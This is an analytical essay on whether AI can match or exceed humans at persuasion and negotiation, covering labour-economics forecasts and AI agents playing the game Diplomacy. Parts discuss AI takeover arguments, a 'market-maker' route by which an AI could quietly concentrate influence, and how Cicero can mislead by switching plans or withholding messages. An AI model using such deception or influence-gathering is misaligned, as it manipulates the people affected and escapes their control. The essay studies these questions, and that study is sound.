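# Do persuasion, negotiation and political influence resist automation by AI?

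## The claim that social tasks resist automation

A social task is one whose success depends on what other people come to believe, agree to or do. Examples are selling a house, settling a strike, gathering votes for a bill and talking a patient into taking a medicine. Most social tasks call for persuasion, which means changing someone's attitude, belief or action through communication, without force. Economists and computer scientists long expected machines to take over such work well after arithmetic, assembly lines and board games. They expected this partly because the machines of the time could not hold a conversation, and partly because of an argument that machines improve fastest where they can practise easily against a clear score, and that dealing with people offers little of either. Language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, the basis of today's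 chatbots) can now hold a conversation, but the argument about learning is still in dispute.

### Social intelligence as a bottleneck

The best-known version of the claim comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated how much American work computers could take over. Frey and Osborne assumed that computers do well when a problem can be specified so that success is quantifiable and easy to check. Large datasets had made this possible for more problems. Google, for instance, could grade its translation software against United Nations documents that human experts had already translated. Frey and Osborne thought that with enough data computers could do almost any task that didn't involve one of three "engineering bottlenecks": handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence, such as negotiation, persuasion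 and care.

Frey and Osborne based their case for the social bottleneck on the state of the art in 2013. Software struggled to recognise emotion in real time, and struggled more to respond sensibly to it. Even in text-only conversation, programs kept failing at the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which a judge chats with a person and a program and tries to tell them apart. Frey and Osborne attributed this to programs lacking the large amount of common sense that people share and cannot easily put into words. They concluded that computers were unlikely to replace people in such tasks over the next decade or two.

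To turn this into numbers, Frey and Osborne used O*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor that rates occupations on standard scales. They took nine ratings for each of 702 occupations. Four of the nine cover social intelligence: social perceptiveness (noticing how others react and understanding why), negotiation (bringing people together and reconciling their differences), persuasion (getting others to change their minds or behaviour), and assisting and caring for others. In each case they used the "level" of the skill that the job demands.

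Next, with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving a 1 if computers could do every task in the job, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from the nine ratings. It gave every occupation a score f, which it converted into a probability of automation, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so a score of zero meant even odds. Occupations with a probability below 0.3 averaged 48 on persuasion, 44 on negotiation and 51 on social perceptiveness. Those above 0.7 averaged 32, 30 and 37.

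Those averages are closer to a restatement of what the researchers already believed than to a discovery that persuasion protects jobs. Lawyers, clergy, chief executives and marriage therapists were all labelled 0 by hand at the start. When Frey and Osborne hid half the labels, the classifier recovered them well (about 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). This shows that the labellers judged consistently, but nobody could check in 2013 whether they were right.

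In the full ranking, chief executives scored 0.015, lawyers 0.035 and mediators 0.06, as one would expect. But several jobs in which people persuade for a living were rated highly automatable. Telemarketing ranked as the most automatable of the 702 occupations, at 0.99, while door-to-door sellers scored 0.94, insurance sales agents 0.92 and estate agents 0.86. Frey and Osborne argued that high-risk sales jobs such as telemarketing involve interaction without necessarily demanding much social intelligence. The original prediction was therefore narrower than its reputation, since it rated the persuading that executives and lawyers do as hard to automate but not much ordinary selling.

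In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming argued that social tasks resist automation because they depend on tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to state it. Programmers cannot write down rules that no expert can articulate, and reading and reacting to another person's mind is a largely unconscious skill that evolved over a very long time. In Deming's economic model, social skills lower the cost of working together, so team members can trade tasks and specialise. He found that jobs with a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labour force between 1980 and 2012.

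That growth is good evidence that employers valued social skill while machines lacked it, but weaker evidence about what machines could learn. The tacit-knowledge argument applies best to programs that people write rule by rule, whereas a language model learns regularities from examples, including ones that nobody has ever spelled out. As Frey and Osborne pointed out, economists had earlier, in 2003, cited driving in city traffic and reading handwritten cheques as examples of work that computers could not do, but within a decade engineers had made major progress on both.

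Ten years on, Frey and Osborne (2023) revised their view in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They conceded that AI might now replace people in many virtual settings, and that a machine can do a social task if a person can do it remotely. They still expected in-person dealings and long relationships to resist automation. Walmart already used AI to negotiate prices with some suppliers. Amazon used it to manage small contracts, but gave brands such as Nestlé a human account manager. Their rule of thumb was that the more transactional a relationship is, the more easily a machine can take it over. They argued that some social tasks still resist automation because language models have no bodies, because they make things up and so put a company's reputation at risk, and because some persuasion depends on personal trust, as when a doctor convinces a patient to take a life-saving drug.

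Frey and Osborne's 2013 claim concerned what a machine could compute, while the later one concerns whom people trust and what firms will risk, either of which can change without any technical advance. They also suggested that language models compete with average talent rather than with stars, because they learned from masses of ordinary text, and that the models of 2023 might already be close to their upper limit. Later models went well past that limit, so the point about trust is the stronger part of the reappraisal.

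### Why board games gave way first

Frey and Osborne mention the board game Go as a case where the goal is easy to state. This matters because most arguments that social tasks resist automation are about how those tasks differ from games.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, without learning to play. It searched through vast numbers of moves and scored the resulting positions with criteria that people had built in. The comparison with social tasks depends on a later method, reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score for how well it did (the reward signal) and shifts towards the actions that score well. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess and Go this way without studying any human play. The rules of both games are fixed, and a chess player has a few dozen legal moves in a typical position. The rules also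 provide a perfect simulator, a program that computes exactly what follows from any action. AlphaZero could therefore look ahead along one line of play, return to the same position and try another. Each game ended quickly in an unambiguous win, loss or draw.

Practice was also easy to generate. In self-play, a system trains by playing against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of its own strength and needs only computing time. AlphaZero played tens of millions of chess games within a day.

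The remaining advantage is mathematical. Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games: one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when that player follows strategy x and the opponent follows strategy y. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite game of this type, if players may randomise,

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v.

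In words, the first player has a strategy that secures at least v on average whatever the opponent does, and the opponent has one that concedes no more than v on average. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to choose among the three options at random with equal probability, which breaks even on average against any opponent. A player with such a strategy needs no theory of the opponent's mind. Self-play tends to push a system towards it, because a copy of the system can learn to exploit any weakness in the current strategy, and the system learns from its losses to correct that weakness. The process is imperfect. Frey and Osborne recount how in 2023 a human amateur, with a computer's help, beat a strong Go program using tactics it had not encountered in training.

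A social task falls short on every one of these counts, though by different amounts.

The rules of negotiation allow a very wide range of moves. A negotiator may raise a new issue, flatter, threaten to leave, telephone a superior, stay silent or say any sentence in the language. Language models have helped most with this difficulty, because they propose sensible sentences from the start, so a learning system no longer has to search through gibberish.

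Simulation is harder because no program computes how a particular voter will react to a particular remark, and nobody can rewind the voter to try another. A language model can play the person being persuaded, but a system that practises on it learns what persuades the model. Training may then reward the system for exploiting the ways the model differs from real people.

Success in social tasks is also hard to score, partly because the outcome can arrive late. A customer may sign today and cancel next month. A voter may report a new opinion at the end of a conversation, then cast a secret ballot half a year later after hearing from many other sources. Barak and Edelman, in an essay discussed below, describe how delay affects reinforcement learning. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, and the reward arrives only after H steps, the chance of reaching any useful signal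 is (1 − p)ᴴ. With p at 5 per cent, about 36 per cent of attempts survive 20 steps and about 0.6 per cent survive 100.

Two copies of a language model can practise arguing with each other, but they learn to win over copies of themselves. To learn about people, a system needs people, and participants in online discussions of AI often argue that progress must therefore stall, because human practice partners are slow, expensive and easily bored. A million ten-minute conversations would take up about 167,000 hours of other people's time. This argument has force against any plan to have a system learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, but with human partners. It has less force against language models, because they start from a vast written record of people haggling, pleading and arguing, and so reach a fair level before any practice. Chatbots with hundreds of millions of users also already have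 plenty of conversations with people, although the companies that run them seldom learn whether anyone's mind changed.

Finally, few social tasks are zero-sum. A buyer and a seller both prefer a sale to no sale. In a simple bargaining game, two people each name a share of £100 and receive what they named if the shares add up to £100 or less. Otherwise, both get nothing. An equal split is stable, but so is 70 to 30 if both sides expect it. Two copies of a program could settle on either. If a copy that has learned to demand 70 then plays a person who expects half, both get nothing. No demand guarantees a player more than zero whatever the other side does. To do better, a system has to know what people consider normal or fair. Diplomacy, the seven-player game of alliances that Meta's program Cicero plays, presents the same difficulty despite its fixed rules.

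The comparison supports only the conclusion that the method that worked for chess does not carry over to persuasion. Another method might still work. It is also possible that skilled people already persuade about as well as anyone could, which would leave little to gain from any method.

### Is there room above the best human persuaders?

Chess can be played far better than the human world champion plays it, but sceptics doubt that persuasive skill can go as far beyond the best humans. One informal argument is that very high skill ceilings occur mainly in formal systems with clear rules and little noise, and that much of what observers call political genius is having the right personality at the right time.

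Barak and Edelman (2022) developed this idea more fully in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, which responds to the fear that AI systems could take control of society by out-planning everyone in it. They distinguish short-term goals, which produce stand-alone results that others can evaluate (a bridge design, a piece of software), from long-term goals such as running a company or a country, where nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until it has played out. They argue that events become chaotic over long periods and among many unpredictable people. Past some horizon, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, much as an elaborate weather model loses its advantage over seasonal averages, so extra intelligence helps less and less.

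Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, members of parliament about 0.7, and mayors about 0.6. They argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, around three standard deviations above the mean.

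The inference is weaker than it looks. Suppose more intelligence always helps a politician, but charm, stamina and family connections help too. Voters and parties then select for all of these at once, so the winners' average intelligence falls well below the maximum, even though each of them would have benefited from more. The figures also cover only the human range of intelligence, so they are not evidence of what happens far outside it.

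The essay discusses social manipulation only briefly. Barak and Edelman admit to scepticism and observe that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little an advantage in intelligence helps. Critics answered that a person gets the bone more often than another dog would, by distracting the animal or offering something better. Both sides have a point, since arguing with the dog is useless but working out what it would rather have can help.

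The essay's doubt about AI persuasion applies fully only to long-term work, such as building a political coalition over several years. The essay predicted that AI would surpass people in marketing, where persuasion has a short horizon and a measurable result. By its own distinction, one conversation followed by one question about the listener's opinion is also a short-term task.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The humans in this comparison may work in teams or use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI far outperforms humans in relatively few real tasks, such as chess, where human limits such as speed are decisive. In other tasks, including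 forecasting and persuasion, they argue that much of the error is irreducible because it comes from inherent randomness, and that trained people already perform close to the limit.

The self-interest condition greatly narrows the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tests of dangerous persuasion rarely require participants to give up anything significant. In one well-known evaluation of language models, some participants only reported whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Success in such a test is little evidence that an AI could persuade an engineer to sabotage a plant. This criticism of the tests is fair, but it also means that AI could achieve many impressive results in elections or shops without counting against the prediction.

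Narayanan and Kapoor add that they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. But patience may be important in persuasion. An AI canvasser that never tires, never takes offence and answers the ninth objection as carefully as the first has an advantage that training cannot give a human team. Whether to call this better persuasion or greater stamina is partly a choice of words.

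### The case for superhuman persuasion

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. Journalists still compare new experiments with his forecast, as The Decoder did in *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information*. Altman made the forecast in a single sentence on social media and gave no mechanism, so it carries little weight as an argument. It is useful because it reverses the order that Frey and Osborne had assumed.

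*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats writing a persuasive message as a computational problem and analyses what resources it takes for a natural or artificial mind. It proves that finding such a message is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, while a listener can easily check the message once they receive it. A trial lawyer, for example, can spend months assembling an argument that a jury follows in an afternoon. If the hard part of persuasion is this search, machines that search quickly should become good at it. But NP-hard problems are hard for computers too, so even these machines are unlikely to persuade perfectly.

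Another argument, which appeared in 2026, concerns influence without psychological tricks. The simplest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that serves both parties' interests and offer true evidence that it does. Any two people soon run out of such actions. A broker who knows what hundreds of people want can find many more, because A may have what B needs while B can help C, and the broker takes a share of every exchange in money, information or goodwill. The broker is modelled on the market maker in finance, who profits by standing ready to buy and sell when others want to trade.

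Lyndon Johnson's career in the US Senate illustrates how trading favors can build influence. When he became Democratic leader, the post had almost no formal power. Committee seats went largely by seniority, often to senators who would have preferred a different one. Johnson traded the 203 seats, along with votes, campaign money and local projects, and gained immense influence even over colleagues who disliked him. An AI system could keep track of far more people and search far more combinations of trades. On this view, honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, since deception could only add to it, and for a sufficiently intelligent AI that bound is probably well above human level.

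Lower bounds of this kind are logically sound, because someone who may use more methods can do at least as well as someone limited to fewer. The claim that the bound is high is more doubtful. Sceptics reply that exaggeration often works better than the truth, and that decades of honest public health campaigns about diet and exercise have had modest results. Defenders answer that these campaigns ask for effort today in return for benefits in thirty years, a trade most people do not want, and that an honest persuader should look for better trades. But if "interest" means whatever people turn out to act on, this answer makes the claim true by definition, since every successful act of persuasion then serves the listener's interest.

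The market-maker argument can hold even if the sceptics' main premises are true. An AI could gain influence by brokering honest deals even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no AI will ever beat a trained team at talking people into harming themselves. Each senator who traded with Johnson came out ahead, and one who refused would have lost a committee seat while barely reducing Johnson's power. Bargains that benefit everyone who signs them can still concentrate influence in a way that few of the signatories wanted. Each bargain also brings its own benefits soon, so none requires the long-range planning that Barak and Edelman think is beyond prediction. Rival brokers might limit any single broker's power, provided that a small early lead does not compound.

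*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor on broader grounds. It says they are deeply wrong to picture AI as merely a new tool, and it disputes how they reason from the spread of earlier technologies. If that objection succeeds, it weakens their general case for gradual change but leaves their persuasion forecast largely unaffected. The forecast depends on a separate premise, that trained people are already near the limit of persuasive ability, which only measurement can settle.

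### What would decide the matter

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled, well-paid human persuaders. This answers the objection that AI has only beaten amateurs. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the result matters to the extent that the people being persuaded had something to lose by giving in.

A fair test of their prediction would establish in advance which choice is better for the person being persuaded. For instance, it could offer two payments of known size and reward the persuader whenever the person takes the smaller one. Otherwise, critics and defenders could disagree about what the person really wanted. The human persuaders should be trained, work in teams with simple tools, and get as much time as the machine. If the machine still led by a wide margin, the prediction would fail.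 Ties across several such tests, repeated as models improve, would support it.

Barak and Edelman's claim is about how much persuasion improves as models become more capable, so a single contest cannot settle it. A better test would hold the task constant and vary the model's ability. If persuasion levelled off while the same models kept improving at mathematics or programming, that would be the kind of diminishing returns they describe. Steady improvement in persuasion would count against their claim, more so in a campaign lasting months than in a ten-minute chat. If their argument about the cost of human practice is right, skill that a system acquires on simulated people should fade when it deals with real ones. One clear case of such skill carrying over intact would seriously weaken that argument.

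Altman's forecast concerns the order in which AI gains abilities, and it would be wrong if AI came to outdo people at most other intellectual work while only matching the best human persuaders. The market-maker argument needs evidence from outside the laboratory. An AI broker would have to find bargains that human brokers had missed and gain lasting influence from arranging them, and the parties would have to still endorse those bargains a year later. The argument would be weaker if valuable bargains proved rare, or if people declined to tell a machine what they want.

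The trust barrier in Frey and Osborne's reappraisal may be the easiest to check, because businesses test it whenever they decide who handles an important client. It would count against the barrier if a large supplier were content to leave its main account to software, or if patients followed a chatbot's advice on their medicines as faithfully as their own doctor's. If the same words are still more effective coming from a person in the room than from a screen, the barrier remains, however well the machine writes.

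## Diplomacy: a board game won partly by talking

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each in charge of a European power on the eve of the First World War, fight for control of the continent. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. Each power starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. On every turn the players first negotiate privately in pairs. They may say anything they like, and their agreements are not binding. Everyone then writes down one order for each unit, and all the orders take effect at the same moment.

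The rules give players a strong reason to talk. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Few powers can advance alone early in the game, so much of the negotiation consists of asking neighbours for help. Allies have to agree on exact moves, because a French army ordered to support a German move into Belgium achieves nothing if the German army goes to Holland. Each also has to judge whether the other will keep the agreement. The game's publisher promised that "the most skillful negotiator will climb to victory". USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) quotes this line, then disputes that it holds for machines.

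Many games end without an outright winner. Organisers then often divide one point among the players in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds. A player with 10 centres facing six rivals with 4 each gets 100/(100 + 6 × 16), or 51 per cent. Seven equally good players would average one seventh each, or about 14.3 per cent, which is the best baseline for most of the scores below.

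Like chess, Diplomacy has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear final score. It differs from chess because success also depends on partners, who talk to each other.

### Why self-play fails with human partners

Researchers began with "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a program called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) built a program that combined imitation of human games with a search one turn ahead. It ranked in the top 2 per cent of players on a popular Diplomacy website.

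AlphaZero had learned chess without such records. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a Diplomacy program that also learned only by playing against itself. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, with an average score of 87 per cent, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one copy of DORA among six copies of Gray and colleagues' program scored 11 per cent, below an equal share of about 14 per cent. One copy of that program among six copies of DORA scored 1.1 per cent.

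DORA played well enough to crush a lone outsider, but it had learned to cooperate only with itself. Suppose two allies can take a province by having either unit attack while the other supports it. Either plan works if both players choose it. Copies of a program that train together settle on one plan, and nothing in their training reveals whether people prefer the other. Even two runs of the same training method can produce incompatible conventions. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained a second DORA from a different random start, each version scored only about 3 to 8 per cent among six copies of the other.

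Von Neumann's guarantee of a safe strategy covers only two-player zero-sum games. Self-play still worked in six-player poker, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Diplomacy offers many, and the need to talk to other players makes self-play even less suitable. A program that learned to communicate only by playing itself would almost certainly invent a private code instead of learning English, however much computing time it had.

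### Planning that stays close to human play

The remedy was to let a program search for good moves while penalising it for straying from what people do. Let τ (tau) be a policy, meaning a set of probabilities over possible moves, that a program has learned by imitating people. Let u(a) be the value of move a. The planner looks for a policy π that makes the following as large as possible:

average of u under π − λ × KL(π‖τ)

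KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ. It is the average under π of ln[π(a)/τ(a)], so it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on moves that people rarely make. The number λ (lambda) sets the strength of the pull towards human play. At the best π, moving a little probability from one move to another cannot help, which requires u(a) − λ ln[π(a)/τ(a)] to be the same for every move. Rearranging gives

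π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ),

where ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1.

For example, people might choose one move 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, so τ = (0.9, 0.1), even though the second is better, with u = (0, 1). With λ = 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the second move is chosen about 23 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, its weight rises to 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,203, and it is chosen over 99.9 per cent of the time. A player with a very large λ therefore copies human habits, including blunders, while one with a very small λ picks the highest-value move regardless of how often people choose it.

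In a real game, the value of a move depends on what the other six players do, and they are also choosing their moves. The planner therefore starts with an estimate of every player's policy. It applies the rule to each player in turn, averages the result with its earlier estimates, and repeats these steps until the predictions settle.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule in both the training and the play of a program called Diplodocus. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types, some with a high λ and some with a low one, but chooses its own moves with a very low λ. It therefore predicts roughly human play from the others without having to copy their mistakes.

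The team tested two versions of Diplodocus in 200 games without talk. Each game had one program and six people, drawn from 62 players who ranged from beginners to experts. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions ranked first and third, with average scores of 27 and 26 per cent. DORA scored 13 per cent and came 32nd. Another program, which had learned the best reply to a pure imitation of human play, scored 23 per cent and came sixth. The margins of error were around 4 points, so the tournament cannot show that Diplodocus was better than the best people in it, or even clearly better than the sixth-placed program. The results do show how much a program gains from being able to predict what people will probably do.

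### How Cicero works

Cicero, which Meta's AI researchers presented in 2022, added conversation. It was built only to play Diplomacy and has little in common with a chatbot asked to play the game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that picks moves and a language model that writes messages about them. Both learned from records of 125,261 games on the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversation, with nearly 13 million messages in all.

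Cicero first predicts what each player will do. A model trained on the human games uses the board and Cicero's conversation with that player to estimate which orders a person in that position would give. The planning rule takes this estimate as τ and adjusts it for the player's own interests, because imitation alone can give too much weight to what players say. Cicero has no separate lie detector, but if a player promises to withdraw and would gain a lot by attacking, the rule raises the predicted chance of an attack.

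Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, as France, has offered England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero puts the chance that the English fleet will retreat at 85 per cent and pulls back its own. If England replies with hostility, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90 per cent and prepares to fight. If England accepts on condition that France vacate two important provinces, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would expose it too much.

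Players talk in private, so Cicero predicts each player's policy using only its own conversation with that player. If it plots with Italy against Austria, for example, its forecast for Austria must not assume that Austria knows. Cicero then samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves and gives more weight to those whose moves tend to occur together, because the other players may be making deals it can't see.

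Cicero then chooses its own orders by picking the move with the highest value of u(a) + λ ln τ(a), where λ is only 0.003. In the two-move example above, it would choose the less usual move whenever that move's advantage exceeded 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.007. The preference for human-like moves, and for moves that fit the conversation, therefore does little more than break near-ties. Cicero uses larger values of λ to predict what other people will do.

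The values come from self-play, in which the planning rule kept the practice games close to human behaviour. These games contained no conversation, because simulating it would have taken too much computation. Instead, the team relied on human players' orders, which reflect the agreements they made. If the French and German orders in the records tend to fit together, a model of the joint orders captures some of the effect of conversation without simulating it.

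The language model comes in only after this. It has 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by later standards. The team trained it first on internet text and then on the Diplomacy messages. To make it steerable, they labelled each training message with an "intent", meaning the moves by sender and receiver that the message was about. The orders that players eventually gave would have been poor labels, since people lie and change their minds. So the team trained another model on exchanges that looked truthful and used it to infer which moves each message implied. On a small test set, the inferred moves matched the content of the message 97 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for a simpler method.

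During a game, the planner supplies the intent, which consists of a move for Cicero and a move for the other player. Cicero's move is the one it currently plans to make. The other player's move is the one that helps Cicero most among those the player is likely to accept. Cicero recalculates both moves after every message. If the plan is for an Italian army to support an Austrian attack, the language model writes a request for that support.

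Expert players rated messages written for 126 game situations. The language model wrote messages that fitted the state of the game 62 per cent of the time when it was given neither the board nor the intent, and 87 per cent of the time when it was given both. The share that the experts considered notably better than an average person's messages rose from 21 to 37 per cent.

Finally, filters discard bad messages. A set of 16 classifiers caught 83 per cent of nonsense messages in a test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the plan, though it caught only 65 per cent of these. A third estimates how the other players would respond to a message and blocks it if it would leave Cicero worse off, for example by warning a player whom Cicero plans to attack. In 62 per cent of cases, experts preferred a message that passed this filter to one it blocked.

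The design makes Cicero fairly honest, because it bases each message on the move it plans at that moment. It can still mislead by changing its plan later or withholding a damaging message, but it has no procedure for inventing a false plan and arguing for it.

### The league result

Meta entered Cicero anonymously in an online league from August to October 2022. Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, with five-minute negotiation periods, and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, more than twice its opponents' 12.4 per cent. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

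Comparing Cicero's score with its opponents' average makes the result look more impressive than it is. The seven scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so a player who averages 25.8 per cent leaves the other six an average of 12.4. Cicero scored about 1.8 times an equal share, which is 14.3 per cent. The rankings are more informative, and they put Cicero among the strong players in a fast online league, though not above all of them.

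Nobody in the league identified Cicero as a machine during play, although one player voiced a suspicion about one of its accounts after a game. The site tells users that it has taken part in AI research, but opponents did not know a program was in their game. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect the time pressure helped, since people also make mistakes when they have five minutes to talk to six others. A slower format with longer, more detailed negotiations would have been harder for Cicero.

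The league measured only the final score, so its results could not confirm press reports that the machine had mastered negotiation and trickery. Diplodocus had averaged 27 per cent against people in games without conversation. The two sets of opponents differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they show that planning alone can produce a lead of this size.

### Did Cicero win by persuading people?

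In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate Cicero's tactics from its communication. They ran 24 games, with more than 200 hours of human play in total. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining places. The researchers told the human players that programs were taking part and asked them to guess which powers the programs controlled. The human players also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

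The study's most useful contribution is its method for measuring persuasion. Before each round of negotiation, people entered the orders they meant to give, and Cicero's intended orders came from its internal plan. A parser trained on thousands of hand-labelled messages then turned the conversation into a formal notation that showed which moves the players had suggested or promised. A suggestion counted as successful persuasion if the receiver's final orders included it and their original plan did not. A promise counted as a broken commitment if the player did not make the promised move.

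Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. The average number of centres held at the end is a fairer measure. As Austria, people finished with 1.0 centres and Cicero with 7.9. As Turkey, the figures were 1.1 and 6.9. The gap was small for France and Italy.

Cicero did not have the same advantage in persuasion. People and Cicero both made suggestions in about 8 per cent of their messages, with very different success:

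| Sender and receiver | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Human players were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when the listener was human. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication.

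They also varied the messages directly, in 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could communicate and four stayed silent. Depending on the game, the three exchanged normal messages, messages reduced to statements about moves, or random messages from old games. Players did best with messages about moves, which gained them about 0.2 centres more than random messages. That difference was too small to distinguish from zero, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres.

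This supports the view that Cicero's skill is mainly tactical, but it doesn't show how much talking helps Cicero against people. Copies of Cicero share the same habits and can predict one another without talking, as the copies of DORA could. People cannot predict a silent stranger so easily and may well gang up on one. To measure the effect of talking, someone would have to mute Cicero in some games with people and compare the scores, which was not done in the 180 games.

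The persuasion figures have a similar weakness, because people knew that they might be talking to a machine and became good at spotting it. By the end of a game, their guesses scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They judged 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages to be lies, against 7.1 per cent of those from other people, although Cicero broke fewer commitments. By their own marking, they also lied in about 5 per cent of the messages they sent Cicero, against 2 per cent of those they sent one another. The low success rate may therefore partly reflect distrust of machines.

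Suspicion of machines may help explain people's advantage in persuasion. In the table, that advantage shrank to 8.6 per cent against Cicero's 7.0 per cent when the receiver was a copy of Cicero, which does not treat machines with special suspicion. It could also have shrunk because Cicero pays little attention to anyone's wording, so that speaking skill makes little difference.

The definition of persuasion may also understate how persuasive Cicero is. Cicero tends to propose moves that it expects the other player to be willing to make. If the player was already planning the move, agreement does not count as persuasion, even if the message reassured them enough to go through with it. The detectors were also wrong in about a fifth of the cases they flagged as persuasion and about half of those they flagged as broken commitments.

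Jonathan May, one of the researchers, stated the conclusion more strongly in USC Viterbi's account, calling what Cicero says during a game "garbage" that does not reflect what it is doing. The commitment figures are in tension with that, since Cicero kept its promises more reliably than people did. Its messages may well have been poor conversation, and vague or irrelevant remarks would not count as broken promises. But a player that keeps its specific promises is a useful ally in Diplomacy, even if its other messages are poor.

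Even in games between people, it is unclear how much talk contributes to winning. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, such as discussing specific moves, building rapport, apologising and offering reassurance. Players who used any of these tactics more in a given game year tended to gain more centres that year. The correlation was strongest for talk about specific moves, at 0.24. A program given only the tactics could predict whether a player would gain centres with about 61 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These associations are modest, and they do not show that the talk caused the gains, since a player with a promising attack has more to discuss. Winners did use the tactics more often than losers even when both held the same number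 of centres, which makes it less likely that position explains the whole association.

### General language models at the board

Later work has tested whether language models still need a design as complex as Cicero's. For choosing moves, specialised training still helped greatly in 2025. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) had a general language model decide on orders one unit at a time, so it did not have to choose among an astronomical number of combinations. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, specialised set of data) using values calculated with the human-anchored planning rule. In games without talk against a mixed field of programs, the fine-tuned model scored 23.0 per cent and the part of Cicero that chooses moves scored 20.8 per cent, though the new model used only 1.5 per cent as much training data.

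The same study shows that the general model could do little alone. Against six copies of DipNet, the 2019 program, it scored 0.2 per cent when it had to choose all its orders at once. Deciding unit by unit raised this to 9.9 per cent, still below an equal share of one seventh. Fine-tuning the model as well brought the score to 29.4 per cent. No people took part, so the scores don't measure how well the model cooperates with them.

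Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, restored negotiation and used off-the-shelf language models without fine-tuning. They gave the models a text description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. The score combined years survived, centres held and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2 and Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, followed with 40.6, while the weakest model scored 29.4. Models that users rated higher in general conversation also tended to do better at Diplomacy (a correlation of 0.65). Yet the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, a high rate even for a human beginner.

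The models often left their units standing still, perhaps because their training data contained little about Diplomacy strategy. When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small in strong terms to attack, it won nine games out of ten as France instead of three, without any further training. Some of the apparent weakness of general models therefore came from how the researchers had prompted them.

Talk did not clearly help the best player. o3 and Kimi-K2 were almost level when the players could talk, but o3 led by 3.1 points when they couldn't. The other powers had stayed on unusually good terms with o3 even as it grew, and the researchers suspect that it was reluctant to take territory from its friends. If so, o3 was good at keeping allies but won fewer centres as a result.

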